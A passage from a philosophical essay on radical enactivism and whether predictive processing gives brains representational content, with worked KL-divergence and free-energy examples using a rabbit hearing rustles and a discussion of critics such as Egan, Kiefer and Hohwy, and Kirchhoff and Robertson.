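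She also argues that animals can already represent things falsely. Small male field crickets produce courtship calls that make them seem larger. Vervet monkeys have different calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and the calls don't resemble the predators. The crickets are weaker evidence, since a call can mislead a female without misrepresenting anything, just as a false ring can mislead someone estimating a tree's age. The monkeys pose a harder problem for Hutto and Myin, because their calls guide other monkeys much as a bee's dance guides other bees.

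*Keeping cognition kinky*, a radical enactivist reply to Moyal-Sharrock, holds that contentful thought needs its own explanation and isn't a "mere elaboration" of earlier cognition. A difference in kind can arise without a gap. Nobody could be offside before football had an offside rule, although players had stood in the same places, and people could have arrived at the rule in small steps. But Hutto and Myin admit, in a passage Moyal-Sharrock quotes, that their story "can't fill in all the relevant details". Until someone does, it is hard to be sure that there is no gap between earlier cognition and contentful thought.

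### Does science need content in the brain?

Another line of defence appeals to explanation in neuroscience. Matteo Colombo argued in 2013 for positing neural representations, and Hutto and Myin replied that his arguments failed badly. Colombo answered in *Neural Representationalism, the Hard Problem of Content, and Vitiated Verdicts* (2014) by clarifying which kind of neural representation he meant. On the related question of the burden of proof, Miłkowski argues that a psychologist can use the notion of content to explain other things without first having a naturalistic theory of it, just as an experimenter can take measurements without first explaining what objective measurement is. This seems right about scientific practice, but it doesn't settle whether the explanations are true, because Hutto and Myin think they would work as well without content.

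Raleigh objects to that last claim. We could in principle explain an animal's movements by physics and chemistry alone, but this doesn't make biological explanations redundant. He adds that Hutto and Myin accept content in people who speak, so they also have to explain how the content of a thought can affect what someone does.

He then argues, with an example borrowed from Daniel Dennett, that the social account of speech leaves room for content in the brain. Suppose a pocket calculator's numerals mean something only because humans use them in arithmetic. An engineer may still need to say that one part subtracts and another carries the one. The content of these parts would derive from a human practice, but it could still help explain how the device works. The same might be true of parts of a speaker's brain. This is a good reason not to call all neural content a confusion, but it doesn't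 help with the rabbit, which has no such practice for its content to derive from.

Neumann (2023), in *The Hard Problem of Content and Why We Should Solve It*, appeals to human memory, including that of infants who can't yet speak. She relies on a 2014 experiment by Barr and colleagues. Infants look longer at a new picture than at one they remember. After seeing a picture for ten seconds, infants of six and twelve months showed this preference only when tested immediately. At eighteen months they still showed it after a day, but not after a week. The experimenters then paired the pictures with a task that infants remember for longer, in which an adult took a mitten off a hand puppet, shook the puppet and put the mitten back. After some changes to the design, infants of all three ages remembered the picture after delays that had been too long before.

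Neumann infers that infants store these memories according to how they belong together. She argues that the brain must therefore store each memory as something, and that doing so involves content. She reasons in the same way from agnosia, in which brain damage can leave someone able to recognise animals but not fruit. Both cases are evidence of sorting, but a machine can sort coins without representing any of them as a pound. Hutto and Myin want an explanation of the step from sorting to representing. Neumann answers that content comes from the brain's processing powers, which locates the step in the brain but doesn't explain it.

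She also compares people with Herbert, a robot that Rodney Brooks built to collect empty soda cans. Someone would have to reprogram Herbert to collect glass bottles, whereas people can change their own goals. Neumann attributes this flexibility to content. For the comparison to count against radical enactivism, she would have to show that learning without content couldn't produce the same flexibility.

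### Content as the theorist's gloss

Frances Egan keeps the word "representation" but rejects the idea that content is a natural property which a theory has to explain. Her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation* defends three claims, which she summarises in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*. The first is that no special relation makes a state a representation. The second is that the same kind of state could have had a different content, or none. The third is that people always attribute content for some practical purpose, so content is a gloss, or informal characterisation.

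One of Egan's examples is an early stage of vision that takes the light intensity at points in an image as input and outputs the rate at which the intensity changes. The scientific theory specifies this mathematical function, the steps that compute it, and the neurons that carry out the steps. It also includes facts about the animal's normal surroundings, such as that sharp changes in intensity tend to occur at the edges of objects. Egan thinks this is enough to explain how the animal finds edges. When a scientist adds that a state represents an edge, this gloss connects the mechanism to the ability being explained and lets the scientist classify the mechanism's results as accurate or mistaken. On her view, the states are accurate or mistaken only relative to such a gloss.

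She applies this to the frog too. A theorist can gloss the frog's state as meaning "fly" to explain its place in its environment, "food" to explain its survival, or "small dark moving thing" to explain how it catches prey. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that uncertainty about which content a state has doesn't show that it has none, or that its content depends on our interests. How a mechanism works, and the system and environment it works in, make some contents far more plausible than others. Orlandi also notes that a realist would ask why the theorist's description predicts the system's behaviour so well.

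Hutto and Myin respond to this kind of view in *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* (2020). They acknowledge that their arguments assumed opponents with a substantive notion of representation, which entails that some mental states carry content. Deflationists who treat talk of representations as convenient labelling make no such claim, so the hard problem does not arise for them. But they avoid it by conceding most of what Hutto and Myin say about basic minds, since on Egan's view too, nothing in the rabbit is false except under somebody's gloss.

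The two sides disagree more about people, because Egan extends her account to beliefs, while Hutto and Myin hold that a speaker's claims really have content. This is a difficulty for Egan, since a theorist who glosses a state as "fly" must already mean something by the word. The social account of speech could explain how. In *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, Chirimuuta sees a similar division in Egan's work between explanations in cognitive science, which deal with causes, and talk of content, which belongs with reasons. On this reading, content doesn't have to meet the strict demands of naturalisation.

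### Which objections do damage?

Miłkowski's first objection is the most damaging, because it forces Hutto and Myin to rely on their disputed claim about functions instead of their much stronger claim about covariance. Raleigh's objections also weaken their case. If they accept ur-intentionality, they can't reject teleosemantics for its problems with history and indeterminacy, because ur-intentionality has the same problems. His calculator example undermines their claim that talk of neural content is always confused.

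The charge of nihilism, the appeal to scientific practice and Neumann's evidence shift the burden of proof to Hutto and Myin, who must explain how speech gets content and how memory works without it. But none of the three explains how a state in a rabbit's brain could be false. The objection to the kink concerns their account of speech, so their argument about basic minds would stand even if the objection succeeded. Egan's proposal counts mainly against the idea that neuroscientists should stop talking about representations.

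## Does a measure of mismatch show that the brain represents the world?

Hutto and Myin's critics have had trouble explaining how a state in a rabbit's brain could be false and not merely unhelpful. Kiefer and Hohwy think predictive processing can do better. A predictive system is always reducing a mismatch, and statisticians have a standard measure of that mismatch. This suggests an argument that the brain has content. A state that can misrepresent something must have content. A predictive system has a measure of how far its current estimate misrepresents the causes of its sensations, so that estimate has content.

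Hohwy's 2013 book *The Predictive Mind* already had a chapter on surprise and misrepresentation. In *Chapter 8*, a blog post about that chapter, Kiefer (2014) picked out misrepresentation as one of the two topics that matter most for finding an account of content that fits predictive processing. Kiefer and Hohwy's joint paper supplies the mathematics.

### How far is an estimate from the posterior?

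After one loud rustle, the posterior probability of a fox is 3/7, or about 0.43, and that of the wind is 4/7, or about 0.57. Suppose the rabbit's working estimate hasn't moved yet, and still stands at 0.2 for the fox and 0.8 for the wind. The KL divergence measures how far this estimate is from the posterior. For each cause, we divide its probability in the estimate by its probability in the posterior and take the logarithm. Then we average the logarithms, weighting each by the cause's probability in the estimate. If q is the estimate, h a hypothesis about the cause and e the signal, the formula is:

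KL(q‖p) = Σ q(h) × ln [ q(h) / p(h|e) ]

For the rabbit, this is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.43) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.57), or about −0.152 + 0.269 = 0.117 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

The measure also depends on which distribution comes first. If we put the posterior first and weight by its probabilities, we get 0.134 instead of 0.117. A tutorial by Posit, a company that makes statistical software, gives this asymmetry as the reason for calling the measure a divergence rather than a distance.

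There is a catch. To calculate the divergence, the rabbit's brain would need the posterior, and if it had the posterior it wouldn't need an estimate. Free energy is a way round this. Its formula replaces the posterior with the products of prior and likelihood, which were 0.18 for the fox and 0.24 for the wind:

F = Σ q(h) × ln [ q(h) / p(h,e) ]

With the estimate at 0.2 and 0.8, this is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.18) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.24), or about 0.984. The brain can calculate this quantity one cause at a time, without first working out the total, 0.42, that made exact inference so hard.

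Each of those products equals the posterior probability multiplied by 0.42. So free energy is the KL divergence plus −ln(0.42), which is about 0.868. The second term is the surprise, which measures how improbable the signal was under the model. (The terms seem to add up to 0.985 only because of rounding.) Since the divergence can't be negative, free energy is never less than the surprise. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston, in *A tale of two densities*, therefore describe it as an upper bound on surprise. Kiefer and Hohwy use the same equation with the signs reversed.

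The table shows what happens as the rabbit's estimate moves.

| Estimated probability of a fox | KL divergence | Surprise | Free energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.117 | 0.868 | 0.984 |
| 0.30 | 0.035 | 0.868 | 0.903 |
| 0.43 | 0 | 0.868 | 0.868 |
| 0.60 | 0.059 | 0.868 | 0.927 |

The rustle has already happened, so the surprise stays the same however the estimate changes. Any fall in free energy is therefore an equal fall in the divergence. This lets a brain bring its estimate closer to the posterior without knowing the posterior. Kiefer and Hohwy say that the divergence is accessible from the animal's own perspective. That is slightly too strong, because the animal can't tell from a free energy of 0.984 how much is divergence and how much is surprise. It can tell whether a change made its estimate better or worse, which is enough for learning.

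### Two measures of misrepresentation

Kiefer and Hohwy propose this divergence as a measure of misrepresentation. If it is above zero, the estimate misrepresents the world to some degree. In their example, a dog is most likely out for a walk according to the estimate, but most likely in its pen according to the true posterior.

They prefer this to an older measure that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski proposed in 1983, in an early computational model of perception, which compared how often a network would generate each sensory signal with how often the environment produces it. But two quite different sets of causes could produce the same signals. Suppose that 60 per cent of the rustles in a meadow are loud. One rabbit's model has foxes causing half of all rustles. With the likelihoods we have used so far, the probability of a loud rustle is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. Another rabbit's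 model has foxes causing only a fifth of rustles, but has the wind making a loud rustle with probability 0.525, which also gives 0.6. Both rabbits get a perfect score on the 1983 measure, yet after a loud rustle the first rabbit's posterior for a fox is 0.75 and the second's is 0.30.

The newer measure compares probabilities of causes, so it doesn't have this fault. But it compares an estimate with the posterior of the system's own generative model. If the model is wrong about foxes, an estimate that matches the posterior perfectly is wrong about foxes too. Kiefer and Hohwy accept this and call the misrepresentation it measures "relative". They add a second measure, the KL divergence between the model's posterior and the probabilities determined by the real causes in the environment. An outside observer could in principle calculate this divergence, though Kiefer and Hohwy admit that it would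 be difficult in practice.

Suppose the rabbit has finished updating and estimates the probability of a fox at exactly 3/7. The internal measure is zero because this estimate follows correctly from the rabbit's model. But if the model is mistaken, and foxes in fact cause half of the rustles in this meadow, the correct probability after a loud rustle is 0.75 and the external measure is 0.233 nats.

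Now suppose the model is exactly right about the meadow, where foxes cause a fifth of the rustles, so both measures are zero. This time there is a fox. The rabbit's estimate still favours the wind, and if the rabbit stays where it is, the fox may eat it. People usually have this sort of case in mind when they ask whether an animal can be wrong about something, but neither measure registers it.

Kiefer and Hohwy acknowledge that even the most probable hypothesis will sometimes be false, and they say the best we can hope for is a model that gives a high probability to the true causes most of the time. They present both measures as measures of average misrepresentation.

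We can't simply apply the external measure to a single occasion either. If a fox is certainly there, the real probability of the wind is zero, and the formula divides the rabbit's 0.57 by zero. The result is infinite, as it would be for any rabbit that gave the wind a probability above zero. Putting the facts first in the formula and the estimate second avoids this, and gives −ln(0.43), or 0.847 nats. That is a reasonable score for one guess, but it isn't the measure they propose, and a rabbit could calculate it only if it already knew about the fox.

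On their account, learning connects the internal measure to the world. In the meadow where foxes cause half the rustles, the rabbit's model predicts that 42 per cent of rustles will be loud, but 60 per cent are. The extra errors push the model to change. The world itself supervises the learning, as they put it, so the internal measure is very likely to track the external one over time.

This is plausible for an animal with several senses, although the two models of the meadow show how it could go wrong. The rabbit could eliminate its errors by making the wind noisier in its model when it should have made foxes more common. Kiefer and Hohwy think such coincidences hardly ever happen in real cases, and the smell of a fox would soon distinguish the two models. Even if they are right, this shows only that the internal measure is reliably correlated with the external one, and everybody in this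 debate agrees that a reliable correlation isn't enough for content.

Suppose a system has a single hypothesis, "dog-or-sheep", where most people have two. When it sees a sheep in poor light, it predicts its sensations about as well as anyone. Over time it does worse, because dogs and sheep differ in size and face shape. Their sizes form two clusters, and the system covers both with one bell curve. Its average divergence is therefore higher, and Kiefer and Hohwy conclude that there is no deep difference between this kind of ignorance and misrepresentation.

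But "dog or sheep" is true of the sheep, so the system hasn't picked a false hypothesis. They reply that having one disjunctive hypothesis isn't the same as being unsure between two, and that someone who sorts all animals this way takes the world to be simpler than it is. That seems a fair criticism of the sorting, but the divergence still goes up in a case where the system's answer is true. It therefore measures how well a model fits, which is related to truth but isn't the same thing.

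### Kirchhoff and Robertson's argument

Kirchhoff and Robertson (2018), in *Enactivism and predictive processing*, deny that the divergence gives us any reason to believe in content. They grant that it is a measure of information. Their argument is:

1. The KL divergence is a measure of relative entropy.
2. Relative entropy is the same as covariance, which can be shown "through a set of additional steps".
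3. Facts about covariance don't entail facts about content.
4. So there is no reason to think that the KL divergence measures content or misrepresentation.

If this works, Hutto and Myin's strongest argument would apply to predictive processing. Reducing the mismatch would be a matter of covariance, like that between smoke and fire or between a tree stump's rings and the tree's age.

The first step is uncontroversial, because "relative entropy" is another name for the KL divergence. Kiefer and Hohwy accept the third. They write that covariation is a predictable effect of representation and helps us find out what a state represents, but doesn't make the state a representation. The argument's success therefore depends on the second step. Kirchhoff and Robertson's summary of their argument mentions the additional steps without listing them, so the reconstruction below uses standard information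 theory and may differ in detail from their own derivation.

The natural route goes through mutual information, the measure of correlation from the smoke and fire example. Mutual information is itself a KL divergence, between the joint distribution of causes and sounds and the product of their separate probabilities. For the rabbit's meadow, when the model is right, the two distributions are:

| | Actual probability | Probability if unrelated |
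| --- | --- | --- |
| Fox and loud rustle | 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.084 |
| Fox and soft rustle | 0.02 | 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.116 |
| Wind and loud rustle | 0.24 | 0.8 × 0.42 = 0.336 |
| Wind and soft rustle | 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.58 = 0.464 |

The KL divergence between the two columns is 0.127 nats. If foxes and the wind made exactly the same noises, the columns would be identical and the mutual information would be zero. So this KL divergence does measure how strongly two things covary. The reconstructed argument would then be that the KL divergence and mutual information are both relative entropy, that mutual information measures covariance, and that the KL divergence is therefore covariance.

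That doesn't follow, because mutual information is only one special case of KL divergence, and what is true of it needn't be true of the others. Kiefer and Hohwy use the divergence between an estimate and a posterior, both of which are distributions over causes alone. This divergence has a value after a single rustle, but covariation requires more than one occasion.

The two quantities are more closely related than this suggests, though, which may be why the second step looks right. Suppose a rabbit never updates, so that its estimate stays at the prior. With the posterior first in the formula this time, the divergence between posterior and prior is 0.134 after a loud rustle and 0.121 after a soft one. Loud rustles come 42 per cent of the time and soft ones 58 per cent, so the average is 0.42 × 0.134 + 0.58 × 0.121, or 0.127. This is exactly the mutual information between cause and sound,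 and the two would be equal for any prior and any likelihoods.

An average divergence can therefore equal a covariance if we reverse the order of the distributions, average over all the signals, and assume that the animal learns nothing from any of them. Even then, the covariance is between the fox and the rustle, and the rabbit's estimate doesn't covary with anything.

### Three rabbits

We can test the identity more directly by comparing three rabbits in the meadow. The first always matches its estimate to the posterior. The second never changes its estimate. The third adopts the estimate that suits a soft rustle after a loud one, and vice versa.

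| Rabbit | Fox estimate after a loud rustle | Fox estimate after a soft rustle | Average KL divergence between estimate and posterior | Mutual information between estimate and cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Updates correctly | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.127 |
| Never updates | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.166 | 0 |
| Crossed responses | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.629 | 0.127 |

Divergence is not the same as covariance, because the last two columns don't vary together. The first and third rabbits' estimates covary with foxes to the same degree, yet the first has no divergence and the third has a lot. An observer who knew about the crossed wiring could use the third rabbit to detect foxes as reliably as the first. But the third rabbit itself would do badly, because it would relax when it ought to be alarmed.

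The table also counts against a weaker version of the second step, on which less divergence simply amounts to more covariance. On this view, an animal that reduces its divergence is falling into step with its surroundings, much as two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam can fall into step, so that the position of each carries information about the position of the other. The first two rabbits fit this description, but the third doesn't. Reducing the divergence to zero will normally produce covariance, but an animal can have the covariance without the low divergence, so the two are not the same thing.

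The third rabbit's estimates covary perfectly well with the rustles, but something is still wrong with the rabbit, and this shows up in the KL divergence but not in the mutual information. A representationalist will say that its estimates are false, or at least inaccurate. So the KL divergence involves a notion of match that covariance lacks, and Kirchhoff and Robertson can't dismiss it simply by repeating what Hutto and Myin say about smoke.

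### Does the conclusion need the identity?

Even so, their conclusion may be right. They also say that the divergence isn't a *sufficient* measure of content, and we can support this without mentioning covariance.

Suppose one bag holds one red marble and four white ones, and another holds three red and four white. The probability of drawing red is 0.2 from the first bag and 3/7 from the second. The KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.117 nats, the same as for the rabbit's estimate and its posterior. The bags differ, but the first doesn't misrepresent the second. So a KL divergence above zero doesn't imply that anything has content. Kirchhoff and Robertson wanted to use the identity to show this, but the example is enough.

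The divergence also doesn't depend on what the probabilities are about. If the rabbit's hypotheses were "heads" and "tails" and the numbers stayed the same, the divergence would still be 0.117. It does depend on pairing the hypotheses correctly. If we compare the estimate's figure for the fox with the posterior's figure for the wind, the divergence changes to 0.289. But wiring could do the pairing by connecting each part of the estimate to the right part of whatever corrects it, without anything specifying that the first hypothesis concerns foxes.

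Kiefer and Hohwy's account of early learning leads to the same conclusion. They say that at the very start a system's models can hardly be called models, and that content about the world emerges only once the system has become largely accurate. But we could calculate a divergence between an estimate and a posterior even then, because the formula takes only two lists of numbers. So on their view there is a stage at which the divergence is above zero and the system isn't yet misrepresenting anything in the world.

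A representationalist could object that marbles are a poor comparison. Nothing makes the first bag match the second, whereas a predictive system constantly corrects its estimate towards the posterior, which makes the posterior a standard for the estimate. This difference is real, but a thermostat also reduces the difference between a room's temperature and a setting, and a room that is too cold isn't false. To conclude from the system's tendency to reduce the gap that the estimate is wrong while a gap remains, we need a reason to think that the estimate *ought* to match. Natural selection might provide one, but that returns us to the dispute over whether falling short of a biological function can make a state false.

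The asymmetry of the divergence doesn't provide the standard either. The order of the distributions determines which one supplies the weights, and we can calculate the divergence in either order. The arithmetic doesn't establish that the posterior is correct and the estimate is wrong.

Another reply is that the comparison presupposes content. The posterior is by definition a distribution over hidden causes, so anyone who describes a divergence between an estimate and a posterior is already saying that both are about causes such as foxes. According to this reply, Kirchhoff and Robertson cannot accept the mathematics without also accepting the content.

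Kiefer and Hohwy themselves say something close to this. They distinguish a prediction's failure to account for the signal at the level below from its failure to match how things are in the world. Both count as genuine errors, they say, only if the states already have content that can be true or false. They compare this to an argument, in which two people can contradict each other only if each is really saying something.

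A mismatch can be a misrepresentation only if the system already has content. That undermines the short argument for content at the start of this section. Its second premise was that a predictive system has a measure of misrepresentation, but we can't know that unless we already know that the system represents. Otherwise, we know only that it has a measure of the difference between two distributions. The argument may be sound, but it can't persuade anyone who doubts its conclusion.

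Kiefer and Hohwy hold that a model represents something because it resembles that thing strongly enough to have content, and because the system exploits the resemblance. In their view, a model misrepresents when it diverges from the thing while still resembling it in this way, and the KL divergence measures how good the representation is. They add in a note that a model which represented only whatever world happened to fit it exactly could never misrepresent, so there must be an independent standard of comparison. The KL divergence works well enough as a measure for someone who already accepts the resemblance theory. Kirchhoff and Robertson's argument is directed at the measure, so it doesn't refute that theory.

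The claim that the mathematics itself supplies content is less convincing. When a scientist writes "fox" beside 0.2, she decides what the number is about. Ramstead and colleagues say explicitly that the theorist takes this step. They treat an animal's internal states as fixing the parameters of a probability distribution over external states, and describe changes in the internal states as inference. They also say that the theory's "beliefs" are probability distributions associated with physical states, and need not be beliefs in the philosopher's sense, which have conditions under which they are true.

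This doesn't quite settle the question. If the rabbit's internal states really fix a probability that there is a fox, we can score that probability against the facts. If there is a fox, an estimate of 0.43 does better than one of 0.2, and that seems to be a kind of accuracy. To deny this, an enactivist has to say that the states fix a probability for foxes only relative to the scientist's way of assigning numbers to those states. This is much like Egan's view that content is a gloss. It is a respectable position, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics either.

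### Replies to the argument

No published reply seems to deal with the claimed identity between relative entropy and covariance. The closest responses concern other parts of the argument.

Dołęga and colleagues, who edited the journal issue containing Kirchhoff and Robertson's paper, summarise two other contributions to the issue that bear on it. Robert Rupert defends the view, which he traces to Dretske, that mental representations get their content from their causal and informational relations to external things. This conflicts with the third step. If Rupert is right, showing that the KL divergence is covariance does not rule out content. But Dretske's theory also requires that a state have the function of indicating something, so a defence like his would not refute the claim that covariance alone is not content. Kuokkanen and Rusanen argue that cognition could be computation even if Hutto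 and Myin are right that it involves no content. If so, a brain could compute a free energy and reduce it without any of its states being true or false, and an enactivist does not need to explain away the mathematics.

In his later paper with Ramstead and Friston, Kirchhoff makes a different case against representation, one that doesn't depend on covariance. They write out the same equation for free energy that Kiefer and Hohwy use and ask which of its terms correspond to something physical in the animal. They say an animal's internal states encode the approximate posterior, which has "properties similar to those of a structural representation". But they say the generative model isn't encoded in the brain and exists only in the way the whole animal behaves.

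This is a large concession from someone who co-wrote the 2018 argument, although he and his co-authors limit it. They say that the resemblance holds only because the animal's own activity produces and maintains it. Kirchhoff and Robertson had argued that a measure of the approximate posterior's error gave no reason to see representation in the posterior, but the posterior now turns out to be the theory's best candidate for a representation.

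It also changes which two things the divergence could be a mismatch between. Kiefer and Hohwy locate both in the cortex, where connections running up from the senses carry the approximate posterior and connections running down towards them carry the generative model. If so, the rabbit's estimate and the standard for it are both physical structures, and one could correct the other. If Ramstead and colleagues are right, only the estimate has a physical structure of its own, and the standard of 3/7 for the fox belongs to a model we use to describe what the rabbit does.

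## Can predictive processing do without representations?

If an animal's generative model exists only in the way the whole animal behaves, its brain has no model to consult. Hohwy thinks the brain does have a model, which it can check only against activity at its own senses. On his view, the brain sits behind a sensory boundary and infers what lies beyond it. Radical enactivists reject this picture and have tried to explain what a predicting brain does if it isn't guessing about a hidden world.

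### The sealed brain

Theorists define the boundary as a Markov blanket, a term from statistics for the set of states through which the inside and the outside of a system influence each other. An animal's blanket consists of sensory states, which the world affects, and active states such as muscle contractions, which affect the world. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside. Suppose a cell in the rabbit's brain fires with probability 0.8 after a loud rustle and 0.1 after a soft one, whatever made the sound. If we know only that there is a fox, the probability that the cell fires is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, and if we know only that it is the wind, 0.31. But once we know that the rustle was loud, the probability is 0.8 whether or not there is a fox.

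Many things have a Markov blanket. A room's temperature affects the boiler only through the bend in the thermostat's metal strip, so once we know the bend, knowing the temperature doesn't help us predict whether the boiler is on. But we don't conclude from this that the boiler infers the temperature. A blanket also lets the world continuously affect what is inside it. So Hohwy needs the further claim that what happens inside the blanket is inference about what lies outside it.

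*Tools for Thought* (van Es 2021), a doctoral thesis that Myin supervised, argues that the picture is inconsistent as well. In predictive processing, each level of the brain predicts the level below. If we treat the second level as a system with its own boundary, the first level is outside that boundary, so the second level has to represent it. If we treat the whole brain as the system, the first level is inside, so the second level shouldn't represent it. A defender could reply that this is no more contradictory than a passenger being at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the platform. But then what a level represents depends on where we choose to draw the boundary, which is awkward for anyone who thinks content is a plain fact about the brain.

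### Where do the first guesses come from?

Hutto (2018), in *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game*, asks how a brain in this position could start guessing. His main target is the philosopher Andy Clark, who explains predictive processing with a game that Gärtner and Clowes (2017) describe in *Enactivism, Radical Enactivism and Predictive Processing*. One player walks round the other's living room, and the other tries to guess what the first is seeing. The player who is walking speaks only to correct mistakes, so if the guesser says that there is a vase of yellow flowers on the table, silence means that she is right.

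The first player can do this because she already knows what vases are and what would make her statement false. The brain can't get that knowledge from anyone else. It needs hypotheses with content before it can test any, and a correction is no use until there is a guess to correct. Hutto therefore argues that Clark must either explain how mere covariation adds up to content, if the messages in the brain have it, or explain the game differently if they don't.

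Clark answers that a learner can gain the knowledge it needs for prediction by trying to predict. His example in *Surfing Uncertainty*, a post about his book of that name, is predicting the next word in a sentence. Knowing the grammar would help, but a learner can pick up grammar by trying to predict the next word and adjusting after each mistake. Clark calls this "bootstrap heaven", while Hutto thinks that, given the brain's actual situation, it is "bootstrap hell".

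A very simple learner shows how much the answer achieves. Suppose a device has one dial, which gives the probability that the next rustle will be loud. The dial starts at 0.5. After each loud rustle it moves a tenth of the way towards 1, and after each soft one it moves a tenth of the way towards 0. A loud rustle therefore takes it to 0.55, and a soft one after that to 0.495. In a meadow where 42 per cent of rustles are loud, the dial will end up close to 0.42 wherever it started, so nobody has to give the device a first hypothesis. A richer learner, with several senses and spare internal states, could develop a state that correlates with the presence of foxes, because the sounds and smells of foxes tend to occur together and grouping them improves its predictions.

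So Clark has answered the objection that learning can't begin without contentful hypotheses, but he hasn't shown that the learner ends up with any. The first setting of the dial had no content, and every later step was an adjustment of the same kind. Content could still emerge gradually, as a heap emerges from grains of sand, but we would need to know what increases along the way. If the answer is how reliably a state occurs when foxes are present, Hutto can reply that this is only covariance.

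Gärtner and Clowes have a better candidate: they treat error correction as a kind of selection, in which a system alters models that predict badly, much as natural selection removes genes that don't get passed on. Content would then come from the individual's own history of corrections, up to the most recent one. They cite Luc Steels's experiments, in which robots developed shared word meanings by playing language games, and a meaning survived only if other robots could interpret it. Their account deals with the complaint that teleosemantic content lies too far back in evolution to have any effect now, but they admit that it is only a sketch.

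It is hard to say what such selection selects for. The rabbit's brain corrects its model when the model fails to predict signals, not when it is wrong about foxes. Corrections based on sound alone would keep both meadow models, since they predicted loud rustles equally well. If selection by error gives a model the job of predicting anything, the safest description is that it predicts what happens at the senses. The problem is worse if the brain is sealed, because nothing beyond the boundary can ever correct it directly.

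### Attunement

Kenneth Aizawa asked what the brain does if, as radical enactivists claim, it doesn't process information or transform representations. Hutto and Myin begin their answer with Rosa Cao's study of whether parts of the brain send each other contentful signals. Cao concluded that a single neuron could receive hardly any content, perhaps nothing beyond "I'm active!" She compared it to the man in John Searle's thought experiment who follows rules for answering notes in Chinese without understanding them. A neuron responds to conditions right next to it, and evolution has coordinated these responses with events that matter to the whole animal. Hutto and Myin add that learning also coordinates them, and they extend Cao's conclusion to all neural activity. But Cao thinks that areas of the brain may carry a minimal sort of content, and that whole organisms carry more.

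Hutto and Myin also warn against treating information as a substance. They quote the philosopher of physics Christopher Timpson, who says we shouldn't think of transmitting information as like "transporting potatoes, or butter, say, or piping water". On their view, the brain adjusts to regularities without picking anything up or passing it on. Eric Thomson objected in a comment on their post that information isn't a metaphor, because physiologists measure it all the time. But physiologists measure covariance, which Hutto and Myin accept. The two sides disagree about whether the brain does something *to* the information, beyond being in states that covary with other things.

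In *Of Bayes and Bullets*, Michael Anderson proposes replacing "belief", "inference" and "hypothesis" with words such as "guiding" and "targeting". He points out that gunners were among the first to put Bayes' theorem to practical use, and that a targeting computer can use it to set a gun correctly without believing anything. Van Es reaches a similar position by distinguishing a model that scientists use to describe how an animal's states vary with its surroundings from a model that the animal itself uses. An astronomer's equations, for example, describe where a planet will be next year, but the planet doesn't solve them. He thinks that researchers often move from the first sense of "model" to the second without an argument. Kirchhoff and Robertson intended their argument about the KL divergence to allow for an account of this kind, in which a brain can update as Bayes' rule prescribes without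 representing anything.

The planet comparison is limited, because planets don't correct themselves and nothing in a planet corresponds to a prediction error. So the enactivist needs to describe each part of the predictive mechanism without appealing to content. Downey (2017) does this in *Radical Sensorimotor Enactivism & Predictive Processing*, with an argument taken from Orlandi. Error signals and predictions at the lower levels only pass on effects from one group of neurons to the next. A prior is a bias that makes the brain more likely to settle into one state than another. Downey compares it to the pump in a fountain, which keeps most of the water in the bottom bowl and a little at the top without representing any water. Precision is a faster bias, produced by brain chemistry.

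Downey then applies this mechanism to sensorimotor enactivism, which holds that perceiving depends on practical knowledge of how sensations change with movement. For example, things look bigger and sound louder as we approach them. On his view, this knowledge is a set of connections between the brain's inputs and outputs, and predictive processing describes how the connections work.

Orlandi agrees with him only in part. She treats the priors and signals as non-representational, but counts the winning hypothesis as a representation because it concerns something distant, it can occur without that thing, and the organism uses it to plan. Downey replies that what wins is an affordance, an opportunity for action such as a chair's being good for sitting on, and that animals perceive affordances directly. This doesn't explain the rabbit that runs from the wind. There was no fox to escape from,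 so it isn't clear what the rabbit perceived directly. Downey could say that the rabbit just reacted badly, but he would then be relying on Hutto and Myin's account of error. Kiefer and Hohwy say that the whole generative model is the representation, so arguments about its separate parts don't address it.

Bruineberg (2017), in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*, objects to comparing the brain to a scientist. For someone standing under a scalding shower, the hypothesis that best fits the evidence is "I am under a shower that is too hot", and any experiment would confirm it. A brain that aimed only at the truth could stop there and let the skin burn. On the free energy account, the body instead treats being scalded as extremely improbable and removes the error by turning the tap. Such a brain is a "crooked scientist", who has already accepted the theory "I am alive" and changes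 the world until the data agree.

Bruineberg concludes that active inference aims at a better grip on the situation, as when a footballer sees a gap between two defenders as a place to run into, rather than at an accurate picture of hidden causes. On this view, the generative model is a model of an animal doing well in its surroundings. Such a model has to be optimistic, and Bruineberg thinks that people acquire the optimism from others who show them how things ought to go. Hohwy partly agrees. He says it would be circular to explain why a brain should reduce its errors by pointing to true representations, and appeals instead to the organism's need to hold itself together.

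The shower example shows that accuracy isn't the final aim, but accuracy could still play a part. A person with shampoo in her eyes first feels for the wall and then reaches for the tap, and Bruineberg himself describes the first action as largely a matter of finding something out. He says that working out the state of the world is at most auxiliary to improving one's grip. A representationalist can accept that, since sailors use charts only in order to arrive, and the charts still represent the sea. Showing that nothing in the bather represents the water as too hot would take a separate argument.

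### The robot cricket

Facchin (2021), in *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism*, grants representationalists their own theory of content and asks whether anything in a predictive system satisfies it, instead of using the hard problem of content. He finds three conditions in their work.

1. The content must be determinate and distal. The state must be about a fox, for instance, and not about "a fox or the wind" or about the sound at the ear.
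2. It must have this content because of a structural resemblance that the system exploits. The resemblance must affect how the system works, and the thing it resembles must matter to the system's function.
3. The content must fit the numbers that the theory's mathematics assigns to the state.

He applies these to a robot controller that Bovet described in 2007. The controller has an artificial neural network for each of the robot's senses and one for its motors, and each network has five groups of neurons.

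| Group | What its activity reflects |
| --- | --- |
| Current state | the camera image now |
| Delayed state | the camera image a moment ago |
| State change | how the image has changed, for example by expanding |
| Predicted state | the image to expect, given what is happening in the other networks |
| Prediction error | the difference between the current and predicted images |

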